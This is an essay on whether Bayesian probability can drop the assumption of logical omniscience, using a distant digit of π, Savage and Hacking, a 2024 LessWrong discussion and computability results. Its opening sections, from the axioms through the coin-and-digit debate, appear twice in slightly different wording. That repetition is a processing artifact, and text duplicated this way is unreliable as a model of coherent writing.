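# Can Bayesian probability be based on what a limited reasoner actually knows?

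## What does Bayesian probability assume about logic, and what is the proposed repair?

Bayesian probability is a theory of rational belief in which belief comes in degrees. A person's degree of belief in a statement, called a credence, is a number from 0 (certainty that the statement is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone equally willing to bet on or against rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.5 in rain. The theory is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman, but the version built on credences owes more to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and L. J. Savage. In the twentieth century, they tied degrees of belief to the bets and other risky choices a person is willing to make.

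Bayesian theory requires a rational person's credences to fit together at any one time and to change in a particular way when evidence comes in. The standard rule for changing them is conditionalisation, which says that a person who learns E should adopt their old credence in H given E as their new credence in H. Logic enters the theory through the axioms of probability, which are the standard rules for how credences must fit together.

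### The axioms and a distant digit of π

Write P(A) for a person's credence in the sentence A. The axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* gives for propositions, come to this for sentences:

1. No credence falls below 0 (or rises above 1, though this half follows from the rest).
2. Every logical truth has credence 1.
3. If logic rules out that A and B are both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

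These axioms seem harmless. "It is raining or it is not raining" is a logical truth, and almost everyone would be certain of it. Together with the third axiom, it implies that P(rain) + P(no rain) = 1, as anyone would expect.

The axioms also imply that a rational person is never less confident of a consequence than of the statement that entails it, however long the derivation. Suppose A entails B, so that A cannot be true while B is false. Then A and not-B exclude each other, and the third axiom gives P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A) + 1 − P(B). Since no credence exceeds 1, P(A) cannot be larger than P(B). The second axiom requires certainty about every logical truth, and philosophers call the two requirements together logical omniscience.

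The standard example of this is a digit of π. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, uses the digit in place 10^100, which nobody can feasibly compute. A person asked whether that digit is odd will probably want to answer "fifty-fifty", even though it is fixed and not randomly drawn.

The probability axioms rule out the answer 0.5 for anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic. A mathematician can recast the calculation of π's digits as a calculation with whole numbers, and a finished calculation of this sort amounts to a proof. Let D be the sentence "the googolth digit of π is odd". If the digit is odd, then finitely many axioms of arithmetic entail D. The person has credence 1 in those axioms, and credence in a consequence can't be lower than credence in what entails it, so P(D) = 1. If the digit is even, the same axioms entail not-D, so P(D) = 0. An answer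 of 0.5 is wrong in both cases, even if the person can't do the calculation, because the derivation doesn't depend on whether they can.

Picking one of the two permitted values doesn't solve the person's problem either. Someone who guesses "odd" and adopts credence 1 ought to accept a bet that wins a penny if the digit is odd and loses a house if it is even. The fifty-fifty answer is plainly more sensible, even though it breaks the axioms. A sound ideal can therefore be poor advice for a bounded agent, meaning a reasoner with limited time, memory and computing power, if the agent's best efforts to resemble it make matters worse. This limits the usual defence of omniscience, which is that the theory describes an ideal and that falling short of an ideal is no objection to it.

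Philosophers object to the assumption of logical omniscience in different ways. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, want a decision theory that judges people by everyday standards of rationality, which do not require omniscience. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, points out that "credence" is a theoretical term, so nobody directly observes that people have credences below 1 in necessary truths. We do observe people saying they do not know the 12th digit of π, accusing a cashier of giving the wrong change after miscounting it themselves, or making a stupid move at chess. Any theory has to account for such behavior, and this is difficult for one that assumes everyone's logic is perfect.

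### True, provable, proved and known

The terms "true", "provable", "proved" and "known" are easy to confuse. A statement of arithmetic is *true* if the numbers are as it describes them. It is *provable* from given axioms if a derivation of it from those axioms exists, even if nobody has found one. It is *proved* once somebody has produced a derivation. An agent *knows* it only if that agent has adequate grounds for it and believes it on those grounds.

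Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that truth and provability differ. As Aaronson explains in *Incompleteness ex machina*, no single system of axioms and rules can give certainty about every arithmetical question. The standard axioms of probability require certainty about whatever follows from things the person is already certain of, but they allow uncertainty about a sentence that the axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor refute, so a logically omniscient person need not know every mathematical truth. They still require certainty about the digit of π, because a long enough calculation would settle it.

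Fermat's Last Theorem says that for any whole number n above 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This was already true in 1900 and followed from the same axioms as it does today, but nobody had a proof. Andrew Wiles announced one in 1993, but it contained an error, which he later got round with help from Richard Taylor. Until the error was found, many mathematicians wrongly believed the theorem had been proved. Anyone slightly less than certain of the theorem that summer was irrational by the standard axioms of probability (assuming certainty about the axioms used in the eventual proof), though by ordinary standards their caution was reasonable. A published proof also doesn't give knowledge of the theorem to people who have never heard of it.

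The proposed repair changes which of the four words the axioms use, so that they depend on what the agent knows instead of what logically follows. The two versions differ on statements that reasoning alone could settle, if anything can, but that the agent has not settled. These statements are a priori but unproved. Philosophers call something "a priori" if it can be known by reasoning, without observation.

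### Savage's question

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) built a theory of decision for a highly idealised "rational" person. He admitted in a footnote that the assumption of logical behaviour is a substantial one, because such a person "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions". The mathematician George Pólya had sketched a programme for a theory of the probability of mathematical conjectures, and Savage concluded that it could never become a truly formal theory. He noted that de Finetti seemed more hopeful.

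A few lines later, the same book treats π rather differently. Savage lists seven things a person might be uncertain about, from whether an egg is rotten to the whole history of the universe. The fifth is the endless series of heads and tails from tossing an everlasting coin, and the sixth is the complete decimal expansion of π. He calls the sixth "a little anomalous" because a person could in principle work out whatever they don't know about π by thinking hard enough. For instance, it is easy to see that π is less than 4, because a circle of radius 1 fits inside a square of area 4, and more elaborate reasoning of the same kind gives as many digits as one likes.

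The anomaly is larger than the wording suggests. In the book, a "state of the world" is a description that leaves nothing relevant out, an "event" is a set of states, and probabilities attach to events. The footnote requires that only logically possible descriptions count as states. The digit is then odd in all of them or in none, so "the digit is odd" can only have probability 1 or 0. But the example requires counting every string of digits that a person might entertain as a state, including strings that contradict the definition of π.

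In 1967 Savage asked whether the theory of personal probability (his name for credence) could be improved by allowing within it for the cost of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox". His draft adds that he was inclined to believe it would, but could not demonstrate it. The Philosophy of Science Association (1967) published his paper on difficulties in the theory at the head of a panel discussion, followed by papers by the philosophers Ian Hacking and Abner Shimony. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* begins with Savage's example of a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person would need to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. If the prize is ten dollars and the machine time costs a thousand, the theory cannot take the thousand dollars into account, because it assumes that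 people already know the logical consequences of what they know.

Savage's question is broader than the proposed repair. To account for the effort of thinking, a theory must let an agent work out whether a calculation is worth doing. The repair only has to let an agent who has not done the calculation hold a middling credence about the result without being irrational. Accounting for effort requires this too, since nobody would bother to compute a digit they were already certain about. But the repair could succeed without explaining how to weigh the effort of thinking.

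### The repair, as proposed in 2024

The same question came up again, apparently independently, on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long discussed probability and decision theory. The forum's user-maintained reference page, *Logical Uncertainty*, defines the subject as probabilistic uncertainty about the implications of one's beliefs. It includes an argument meant to show that a credence of 0.5 in "the googolth digit is odd" leads to disaster. Either "the digit is odd" or "the digit is even" is false. A logically false statement implies anything (the principle of explosion), including that the bettor wins a billion dollars. The bettor gives the false statement a probability of 0.5, so a bet on the digit is worth at least 500 million dollars.

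On 16 September 2024, a LessWrong member who writes as Ape in the coat opened a discussion by applying the argument to a coin. Someone tosses a coin and, without looking, puts it in an opaque box. One of the two possible outcomes is false. If a falsehood implies every statement, a bet on the coin is worth 500 million dollars too. Nobody believes this about coins, so the argument cannot show anything special about digits.

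That seems right as far as it goes, but the argument fails because "the other parity" is ambiguous. If it means "whichever parity the digit does not have", then the bettor knows that the digit does not have it, and the credence is 0, not 0.5. If it is a name for, say, "even", then the credence is 0.5, but the bettor does not know that "even" is the false one and so should not be certain of "if the digit is even, I win a billion dollars". That conditional is true if the digit is odd or if the bettor wins the billion anyway, so the bettor's credence in it should be barely above 0.5. One participant in the discussion made much the same point, that deriving the absurdity requires first proving which parity is false. The argument does work against someone who keeps a credence of 0.5 in "even" while being certain of every conditional that logic and arithmetic make true, and this partial omniscience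 is worse than full omniscience and perhaps worse than none.

Another participant then suggested a seemingly simple solution, which was to stop mentioning logical truths in the axioms. The second axiom now gives credence 1 to the statements that the agent actually knows a priori. The third says that credences add when the agent knows a priori that the two statements exclude each other. The first axiom stays, but it should now include the upper limit of 1 explicitly, since deriving that limit takes a little logic that the agent might not have. These are the knowledge-relative axioms. Hacking had proposed a formal theory along these lines in 1967, and *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) develops it into a version of Bayesianism that permits logical ignorance.

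The restated axioms give the desired result for the digit. The agent knows that every whole number is odd or even and that none is both, so its credences that the digit is odd and that it is even must sum to 1. The agent does not know which it is, so the axioms do not require either credence to be 1. They allow a split of 0.5 and 0.5, but also one of 0.9 and 0.1, and choosing between the two requires a further principle.

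Ape in the coat agreed, adding that a probability should represent one's own state of knowledge, not that of a logically omniscient being. Ape in the coat also asked why this was not already the standard approach, and whether it had hidden paradoxes or problems with formalising the axioms.

### Is a digit like a coin?

Much of the discussion was about whether the two kinds of uncertainty are alike. The case that they are is strong for a single question. The agent is uncertain about the digit because it lacks computing power, and about the coin because it cannot see into the box. Each question has exactly one right answer, and the agent can give each of two possible answers a probability of one half. One contributor observed that cryptographers already work in a similar way. To check whether a very large number is prime, they run a randomised test that any composite number fails with a probability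 of at least 3/4. A composite number therefore passes 50 independent rounds with a probability of at most 4⁻⁵⁰, and people use numbers that have passed to protect secrets.

The main reply was that no consistent world has a different π. One can easily describe the same room and box with the coin the other way up. Given the air currents and the muscles in the thrower's hand, tails may have been impossible, as LessWrong concedes on its reference page, but one can still imagine it without contradiction. Supposing that an odd digit of π is even, however, contradicts the definition of π, and anything follows from a contradiction. Ape in the coat thought this standard was applied unevenly, because nobody can describe in full detail a world that matches all our observations except for one toss, and nobody asks for such a description before assigning a probability to heads.

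For a single digit I think the questioner has the better of it. The trouble starts with many statements at once.

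## What does Bayesian probability assume about logic, and what is the proposed repair?

Bayesian probability is a theory of rational belief in which belief comes in degrees. A person's degree of belief in a statement, called a credence, is a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone equally willing to bet on or against rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.5 in rain. The theory is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman, but the version that uses credences owes more to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and L. J. Savage, who in the twentieth century tied degrees of belief to the bets and other risky choices a person is willing to make.

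Bayesian theory requires a rational person's credences to fit together at any one time and to change in a particular way when evidence comes in. The standard rule for change is conditionalisation: on learning E, the person sets their new credence in H to their old credence in H given E. The standard rules for fit are the axioms of probability, which bring logic into the theory.

### The axioms and a distant digit of π

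Write P(A) for a person's credence in the sentence A. The axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* gives for propositions, come to this for sentences:

1. No credence falls below 0 (or rises above 1, though this half follows from the rest).
2. Every logical truth has credence 1.
3. If logic rules out that A and B are both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The axioms look reasonable. "It is raining or it is not raining" is a logical truth, and almost anyone would be certain of it. Together with the third axiom, that certainty implies that P(rain) + P(no rain) = 1, as anyone would expect.

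The axioms also imply that if A entails B, P(A) cannot be larger than P(B). If A entails B, A cannot be true while B is false, so A and not-B exclude each other. The third axiom then gives P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A) + 1 − P(B). Since no credence exceeds 1, P(A) cannot be larger than P(B). Philosophers call the combination of this result and the second axiom logical omniscience. A logically omniscient reasoner is certain of every logical truth and is never less confident of a consequence than of what entails it, however long the derivation.

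The standard example is a digit of π. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the digit in place 10^100, which nobody can feasibly compute. The digit is fixed rather than random, yet a person asked whether it is odd will probably want to answer "fifty-fifty".

The probability axioms rule out 0.5 for anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic. A mathematician can calculate π's digits using only whole numbers, and a finished calculation of this sort amounts to a proof in arithmetic. Let D be the sentence "the googolth digit of π is odd". If the digit is odd, then some finite set of arithmetical axioms entails D. The person has credence 1 in those axioms, and a consequence must have at least as much credence as what entails it, so P(D) = 1. If the digit is even, the same reasoning gives not-D a credence of 1, so P(D) = 0. Either way, 0.5 is wrong even for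 a person who can't do the calculation, because the derivation doesn't assume that they can.

Picking one of the two permitted values doesn't solve the person's problem either. Someone who guesses "odd" and adopts credence 1 should accept a bet that wins a penny if the digit is odd and loses a house if it is even. The fifty-fifty answer breaks the axioms but is clearly more sensible. An ideal can be sound and still be poor advice for a bounded agent, meaning a reasoner with limited time, memory and computing power, if trying to resemble it makes matters worse. This limits the usual defence of omniscience, which is that the theory describes an ideal and that falling short of an ideal is no objection to it.

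Philosophers differ on how to state the objection to logical omniscience. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, want a decision theory that judges people by everyday standards of rationality, which do not require omniscience. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, is more careful about the evidence. "Credence" is a theoretical term, so nobody directly observes that people have credences below 1 in necessary truths. We do observe people saying they do not know the 12th digit of π, accusing a cashier of giving the wrong change after miscounting it themselves, or making a stupid move at chess. A theory that assumes everyone has perfect logic has trouble explaining this behavior.

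### True, provable, proved and known

This section distinguishes four terms that are easy to confuse. A statement of arithmetic is *true* if the numbers are as it describes them. It is *provable* from given axioms if a derivation of it from those axioms exists, even if nobody has produced one. It is *proved* once somebody has produced a derivation. An agent *knows* it only if that agent believes it and has adequate grounds for doing so.

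Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that an arithmetical sentence can be true without being provable from a given set of axioms. As Aaronson explains in *Incompleteness ex machina*, no single system of axioms and rules can deliver certainty about every arithmetical question. Logical omniscience therefore doesn't require knowing every mathematical truth. The standard axioms of probability require a person to be certain of whatever follows from things they are already certain of, but allow uncertainty about a sentence that the axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor refute. They still require certainty about the digit of π, since a long enough calculation would settle it.

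Fermat's Last Theorem shows the other gaps. It says that for any whole number n above 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This was already true in 1900 and followed from the same axioms as it does today, but nobody had a proof. Andrew Wiles announced one in 1993, but it contained an error, which he later got round with help from Richard Taylor. Someone who heard the announcement and remained slightly unsure of the theorem was careful by any ordinary standard, but irrational by the standard axioms of probability (assuming certainty about the axioms that the eventual proof used). Even a published proof gives someone who has never heard of it no reason to believe the theorem.

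The standard axioms depend on what logically follows, and the repair replaces this with what the agent knows. The two versions differ on statements that reasoning alone could settle, if anything can, but that the agent has not settled. These are a priori but unproved statements, where "a priori" is the philosophical term for what can be known by reasoning, without observation.

### Savage's question

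In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) builds a theory of decision for a highly idealised "rational" person. He admits in a footnote that assuming logical behaviour is a substantial assumption, because such a person "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions". The mathematician George Pólya had sketched a programme for a theory of the probability of mathematical conjectures, and Savage therefore thought that it could never lead to a truly formal theory. He noted that de Finetti seemed more optimistic.

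On the next page Savage treats π rather differently. He lists seven things about which a person might be uncertain, from whether an egg is rotten to the whole history of the universe. The fifth is the endless series of heads and tails from repeated tosses of an everlasting coin, and the sixth is the complete decimal expansion of π. He calls the sixth "a little anomalous" because a person could in principle work out whatever they don't know about π by thinking hard enough. It is easy to see, for instance, that π is less than 4, because a circle of radius 1 fits inside a square of area 4, and more elaborate reasoning of the same kind gives as many digits as one likes.

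The anomaly is larger than the wording suggests, because the example and the footnote require different readings of "state of the world". In the book, a state is a description that leaves nothing relevant out, an "event" is a set of states, and probabilities attach to events. If only logically possible descriptions count as states, as the footnote requires, then the digit is odd in all of them or in none, and "the digit is odd" can only have probability 1 or 0. If every string of digits that a person might entertain counts as a state, as the example requires, then some states contradict the definition of π.

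The Philosophy of Science Association (1967) published Savage's paper on difficulties in the theory of personal probability (his name for credence) as part of a panel discussion, followed by papers by the philosophers Ian Hacking and Abner Shimony. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* begins with Savage's example of a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person would need to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. If the prize is ten dollars and the machine time costs a thousand, the theory cannot take the thousand dollars into account, because it assumes that people already know the logical consequences of what they know. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved by allowing for the cost of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox". In his draft, he added that he was inclined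 to believe it would, but could not demonstrate it.

Savage's question is wider than the repair. A theory that accounts for the effort of thinking must let an agent work out whether a calculation is worth doing. The repair needs to show only that an agent who has not done the calculation can have a middling credence without being irrational. Savage's question depends on this kind of ignorance being allowed, since nobody would bother to compute a digit they were already certain about. But an account of permissible ignorance could succeed without explaining how to weigh the effort of thinking.

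### The repair

Users of the online forum LessWrong keep a reference page, *Logical Uncertainty*, on probabilistic uncertainty about the implications of one's beliefs. Such uncertainty matters well beyond questions about π, because Bayesian reasoning needs the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis, and judging that probability requires knowing what the hypothesis implies.

The page also has an argument that a credence of 0.5 in "the googolth digit is odd" leads to disaster. The digit is either odd or even, so one of those two claims is false. A falsehood of this kind implies every statement (logicians call this the principle of explosion), including that the bettor wins a billion dollars. The bettor gives the false claim a probability of 0.5, and so must give at least 0.5 to winning the billion. A bet on the digit is then worth at least 500 million dollars.

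On 16 September 2024, a LessWrong member who writes as Ape in the coat opened a discussion by applying the argument about digits to a coin. Someone tosses a coin and puts it, unseen, in an opaque box. Either the claim that it landed heads or the claim that it landed tails is false. If a falsehood implies anything, it also implies that a bet on the coin is worth 500 million dollars. Nobody believes this about coins, so the argument cannot show that digits are special.

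That seems right. The argument's mistake is that "the other parity" is ambiguous. If it means "whichever parity the digit does not have", the bettor's credence that the digit has that parity is 0, not 0.5. If it is a name for, say, "even", the credence is 0.5, but the bettor does not know that "even" is the false one and so should not be certain of "if the digit is even, I win a billion dollars". That conditional is true if the digit is odd, or if the billion arrives anyway, so the bettor's credence in it should be barely above 0.5. One participant in the discussion made much the same point, that deriving the absurdity requires first proving which parity is false. The absurdity does follow for a person who keeps a credence of 0.5 in "even" while being certain of every conditional that arithmetic makes true, so omniscience cannot be relaxed in one place and kept everywhere else.

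Another participant offered a seemingly simple solution, which was to stop mentioning logical truths in the axioms. The second axiom would instead assign credence 1 to the statements that the agent actually knows a priori. Under the third, credences would add when the agent actually knows a priori that the two statements exclude each other. The first axiom stays the same, except that it should now state the upper limit of 1 explicitly, since deriving that limit takes a little logic that the agent might not know. These are the knowledge-relative axioms. Hacking proposed a formal theory along these lines in 1967, and Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) develops it into a version of Bayesianism that permits logical ignorance.

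The restated axioms give the desired result for the digit. The agent knows that every whole number is either odd or even and that none is both, so its credences that the digit is odd and that it is even must sum to 1. The agent does not know which it is, so the axioms do not require either credence to be 1. They allow a split of 0.5 and 0.5 but also one of 0.9 and 0.1, and choosing between the two requires a further principle.

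Ape in the coat agreed, adding that a probability should represent one's own state of knowledge, not that of a logically omniscient being. They asked why this was not already the standard approach, and whether it had hidden paradoxes or problems with formalising the axioms.

### Is a digit like a coin?

Much of the discussion was about whether the two kinds of uncertainty are alike. For a single question, there is a strong case that they are. The agent would need more computing power to find the digit and a device for seeing into the box to see how the coin landed, so each uncertainty depends on what the agent lacks. In both cases, the agent can also assign a probability of one half to each of two outcomes. One contributor observed that cryptographers already reason in a similar way. To check whether a very large number is prime, they run a randomised test that any composite number fails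 with a probability of at least 3/4. A composite number passes 50 independent rounds with a probability of at most 4⁻⁵⁰, and people rely on numbers that have passed to protect real secrets.

The main reply was that no consistent world has a different π. One can easily imagine the coin landing tails instead of heads, even though, as LessWrong concedes on its reference page, the air currents and the muscles in the thrower's hand may have made tails impossible. But an even digit where the true digit is odd contradicts the definition of π. Ape in the coat thought this standard was uneven, because nobody can construct in full detail a world that matches every observation so far and differs in one toss, and nobody asks for one before assigning a probability to heads.

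The questioner has the stronger argument about a single digit, but the difficulty comes with many statements at once. Ordinary probability relies on consistent worlds, each of which settles every statement. If a person spreads weight over these worlds and sets the credence in a statement to the total weight of the worlds where it is true, the axioms hold automatically, and learning something means discarding the worlds where it is false. This method fails for digits of π because all the consistent worlds agree on them. One participant asked how to define the probability of P = NP (roughly, that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check) given that the trillionth digit of π is odd. If that digit is actually even, it is odd in no consistent world, so there are no worlds left from which to calculate the probability. The knowledge-relative axioms permit uncertainty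 about the digit, but they do not provide a replacement for the worlds.

The request for hidden paradoxes therefore covers two separate questions, which are what problems the omniscient theory conceals and what problems the repair introduces. The standard theory can omit a rule for learning theorems because its agent already knows them all. That omission predates the repair, so it would be unfair to blame the repair for it. The repair's own problem arises when an agent knows each step of a long proof but has never put the steps together. Credence may not fall across a step that the agent knows to be valid, so the restated axioms still require anyone certain of the first line to be certain of the last. How far the repair relaxes the standard theory's demands depends on what counts as knowing a step.

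## What problems does the assumption of perfect logic conceal?

An agent who already knows every logical truth never has to look one up, spend resources to learn one or estimate whether one holds. People do all three constantly, and the standard theory handles each of them badly.

### Watson's note

Elga and Rayo imagine that Professor Moriarty has given John Watson a logic problem and will set off a bomb unless Watson answers it correctly by noon. Watson has never thought about the problem, experienced logicians take hours to solve it, and noon is seconds away. Moriarty has accidentally left a note with the answer within reach. Watson can read the note, which takes a tiny effort, or answer without reading it.

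Reading the note is clearly reasonable, but the standard theory rules it out. Suppose the problem is a yes-or-no question and the correct answer is "yes". Watson scores 1,000 if the bomb doesn't go off and 0 if it does, minus 1 for the effort if he reads the note. If his credence in "yes" is p, answering "yes" immediately has an expected score of 1,000p, while reading first has a score of 999. At p = 0.5, reading is better by 499. But the axioms fix p at 1 because "yes" is the solution to a logic problem, so answering immediately has an expected score of 1,000, one point more than reading the note first.

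Even a perfect logician can be unsure what is written on the note, because it is a physical object. But reading it can't change the logician's credence in the solution, which is already 1, because conditionalisation never moves a credence of 1. If the note had "no" on it, a Watson who obeyed the axioms would conclude that Moriarty had copied the answer down wrongly. The solution has credence 1 whether credences attach to sentences or, as in Savage's book, to sets of possibilities. The sentence that gives the solution is a logical truth, and the solution holds in every possibility, so its set is the set of all possibilities, which has probability 1.

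In Savage's example of the remote digit, the calculation cost more than anyone could win by it. Watson's note is nearly free and could save lives. The standard theory assigns the information a value of zero in both cases. (For a standard Bayesian, free evidence never has a negative expected value, and logical evidence never has a positive one either.) This failure to respond to logical discoveries also causes the problem of old evidence, in which a scientist discovers that a theory entails something already observed but gains no confidence in the theory.

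Some mathematical information does have value for such an agent, because it may still be unsure of sentences that arithmetic neither proves nor refutes. Yuan describes this as uncertainty about which of the structures that satisfy Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, is the true one. The statement that these axioms are consistent holds in some of the structures and fails in others, so the agent can learn it. Oddly, the agent would therefore pay to learn something its axioms cannot prove, but would pay nothing for a proof.

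### A point in a circle

The trouble extends beyond bets on mathematics, which few people make. *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2012) gives an example. A square sits inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, and a point in the circle is picked at random, with equal areas equally likely. What is the probability that the point lands in the square?

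If the circle has radius r, its area is πr². The square's diagonal is 2r, so its sides are r√2 and its area is 2r². The probability is the square's area divided by the circle's, which is 2/π, or about 0.63661977. Where the point lands is an ordinary matter of chance, unlike a bet on a digit of π, but the person still needs π to calculate the probability from what they know about the set-up.

Now take someone who remembers that π begins 3.14159 but not what the sixth decimal is. For all this person can recall, π could be anywhere from 3.141590 to 3.141600, and 2/π anywhere from about 0.6366183 to 0.6366203. Offer them a ticket that pays a million dollars if the point lands in the square. The fair price is $636,619.77. At $636,619 the ticket is a bargain by 77 cents, but the person cannot tell. It would be a bargain if the missing decimal were 5 or lower and a bad buy if it were 7 or higher.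 (With a 6, it would depend on the decimals after that.)

In most applied Bayesian work, someone has to evaluate an integral or a sum before the theory yields a probability, and they usually settle for an approximation. The axioms don't account for this step. They relate the probabilities of events as if all the arithmetic had already been done.

A sensible person would probably treat the ten possible values of the sixth decimal as equally likely, do the same for later decimals, and average to get a price of about $636,619.30. They would then buy the ticket at $636,619, which is the right decision. But this averaging gives nine-tenths of their credence to values that contradict the definition of π. It also uses the probability that the point lands in the square given that the decimal is 7, although no consistent world has that decimal. So the natural way to handle the missing decimal violates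 the probability axioms, and uncertainty about that decimal directly affects the price of an ordinary gamble.

### The Statistician's Stooge

Someone who knows no decimals of π can use the example in reverse to estimate it. They pick points in the circle at random, count how many land in the square, and use the proportion as an estimate of 2/π. If 6,400 points out of 10,000 land in the square, the estimate is 0.64, which makes π about 3.125. This is a simple version of the Monte Carlo method, which uses random sampling to estimate quantities that are hard to calculate. Scientists routinely use it for integrals that they cannot evaluate in any other way.

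A Bayesian analysis looks easy. If θ is the chance of landing in the square, the reasoner starts with credence spread evenly over all values of θ from 0 to 1 and conditionalises on the results. With 6,400 hits out of 10,000, nearly all the credence ends up between 0.63 and 0.65, centred on 0.64.

However, starting with an even spread of credence breaks the axioms. The statistician knows that θ is 2/π, so putting half their credence on values of θ below 0.5 means having a credence of 0.5 that π is greater than 4. Savage's circle inside a square proves in one line that π is less than 4. The axioms require the statistician to start with all their credence on the exact value of 2/π. No number of points can then shift it, so a method of estimation that works in practice becomes useless if the statistician obeys the axioms.

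The statistician I. J. Good got round this with a device he called the Statistician's Stooge, an assistant who knows which constant is at stake and keeps it secret. The Stooge picks the points and reports only that there were 10,000 independent trials with the same unknown chance of success, θ, and that 6,400 succeeded. Because the statistician doesn't know where θ comes from, the statistician can spread probability evenly over its values and conditionalise on the report without breaking any axiom. The Stooge then converts the answer for θ into an answer for π.

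This works, but only if the statistician ignores evidence they already have. Bayesians normally accept a requirement of total evidence, that credences should rest on everything a person knows. Suppose the statistician remembers from school that π lies between 3.14 and 3.15. Then 2/π lies between 0.6349 and 0.6369. Yet after ten thousand trials and the Stooge's report, the statistician has a credence of only about 0.12 that θ is in that range, because they had to set aside what they knew about π in order to begin.

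The Stooge could reveal that θ is between 0.6349 and 0.6369 without naming it. This is an improvement, and the statistician could also ask for every other fact they have already worked out about the constant. They must not ask for its name, since "θ is 2/π" entails all the decimals. The statistician wants only the facts they have worked out, but the standard theory has no way to separate these from the rest. And once the Stooge names the constant, the axioms again require certainty about its exact value.

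### No algorithm can comply

An agent with enough time could solve the problems described so far. Algorithms can compute the decimals of π, and logicians can solve Watson's problem in a few hours. But more time is not enough for arithmetic as a whole. No algorithm can assign credences that give 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and 0 to every sentence whose negation is a theorem.

The proof supposes that such an algorithm exists and derives a contradiction (assuming, as nearly everyone does, that Peano arithmetic is consistent). Credences can have infinitely many decimal places, so we can only require the algorithm to compute the credence in any sentence to any desired accuracy.

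1. Use the algorithm to build a procedure D that outputs either Yes or No for any sentence. D first obtains the credence in the sentence to within 1/4. It outputs Yes if this approximate value is above 1/2, and No otherwise.
2. A theorem has credence 1, so its approximate value is at least 3/4 and D outputs Yes. A refutable sentence has credence 0, so its approximate value is at most 1/4 and D outputs No. For other sentences D may output either, but it always stops.
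3. Arithmetic can describe calculations, including calculations about its own sentences. By a construction due to Gödel, there is a sentence G that Peano arithmetic proves equivalent to "D outputs No when given G".
4. Run D on G. If D outputs No, that is the result of a finite calculation, and Peano arithmetic can prove the results of finite calculations. It therefore proves G. But D outputs Yes for theorems, so this is a contradiction.
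5. If D outputs Yes instead, then Peano arithmetic proves that D does not output No, so it refutes G. But D outputs No for refutable sentences, which is a contradiction too.

D cannot exist, so neither can the algorithm for the credences. Logicians call the theorems and the refutable sentences computably inseparable, because no algorithm can sort sentences into two groups with all the theorems in one and all the refutable sentences in the other. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, traces the result to a 1958 paper by Raymond Smullyan. Imamura adds that no algorithm can stop on every sentence and be right about every theorem and every refutable sentence, even if it may answer "I don't know" to all the others.

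Searching for proofs of a sentence and of its negation in parallel eventually settles every sentence that can be proved or refuted. If a sentence can be neither proved nor refuted, the search never ends, and the searcher never learns that it will not end. A credence function must also assign values to these sentences, which the search cannot supply.

The result doesn't hold for every branch of mathematics. Imamura mentions Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, and the elementary theory of the real numbers. Each has an algorithm that can determine whether any of its sentences is true, though it may take impractically long. In principle, a computer could therefore be logically omniscient about some subjects, but not about one as basic as whole numbers with both addition and multiplication.

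If the agent has to be certain of every arithmetical truth, provable or not, its probabilities can't be computed or even defined by a formula of arithmetic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, start from Hilary Putnam's two demands on any formal theory of learning from evidence, that its language be rich enough for science and that its probabilities be in some sense accessible. An influential framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982 gives probability 1 to all the truths of arithmetic, so that the interesting uncertainty is about empirical matters. If a formula of arithmetic defined these probabilities, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula can do that. Gaifman and Snir avoided this by requiring a definition only for simple empirical sentences, but Mercier and colleagues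 reply that this gives up the arithmetic that made the language worth having. They find that requiring certainty only about what is provable allows probabilities that a formula can define, but none that an algorithm can compute.

A limited reasoner may be unable to hold the ideal credence in even a single proposition. Vann McGee had argued that if nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, Bayesianism conflicts with the view that minds are computers. Mount (2016), in *We Turing Machines Can't Even Be Locally Ideal Bayesians*, narrows the conflict to one specific proposition. The argument requires countable additivity, the rule that the credence that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive alternatives is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

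For example, suppose we number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and toss a fair coin until it lands heads. Let N be the number of tosses this takes, so that N equals n with probability 1/2ⁿ. By countable additivity, the probability that program N eventually stops is the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every n for which program n stops. The nth binary digit of this probability is 1 if program n stops and 0 if it runs for ever. An algorithm for computing it would therefore tell us which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. We can approximate the probability from below by running the programs and adding 1/2ⁿ whenever program n stops, but we can't compute how far the running total is from the true value.

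### Omniscience as an ideal

Many Bayesians are not troubled by these problems because they regard logical omniscience as an ideal. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci 2018) describes this view as very popular, and *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (Smithies 2015) defends it at length.

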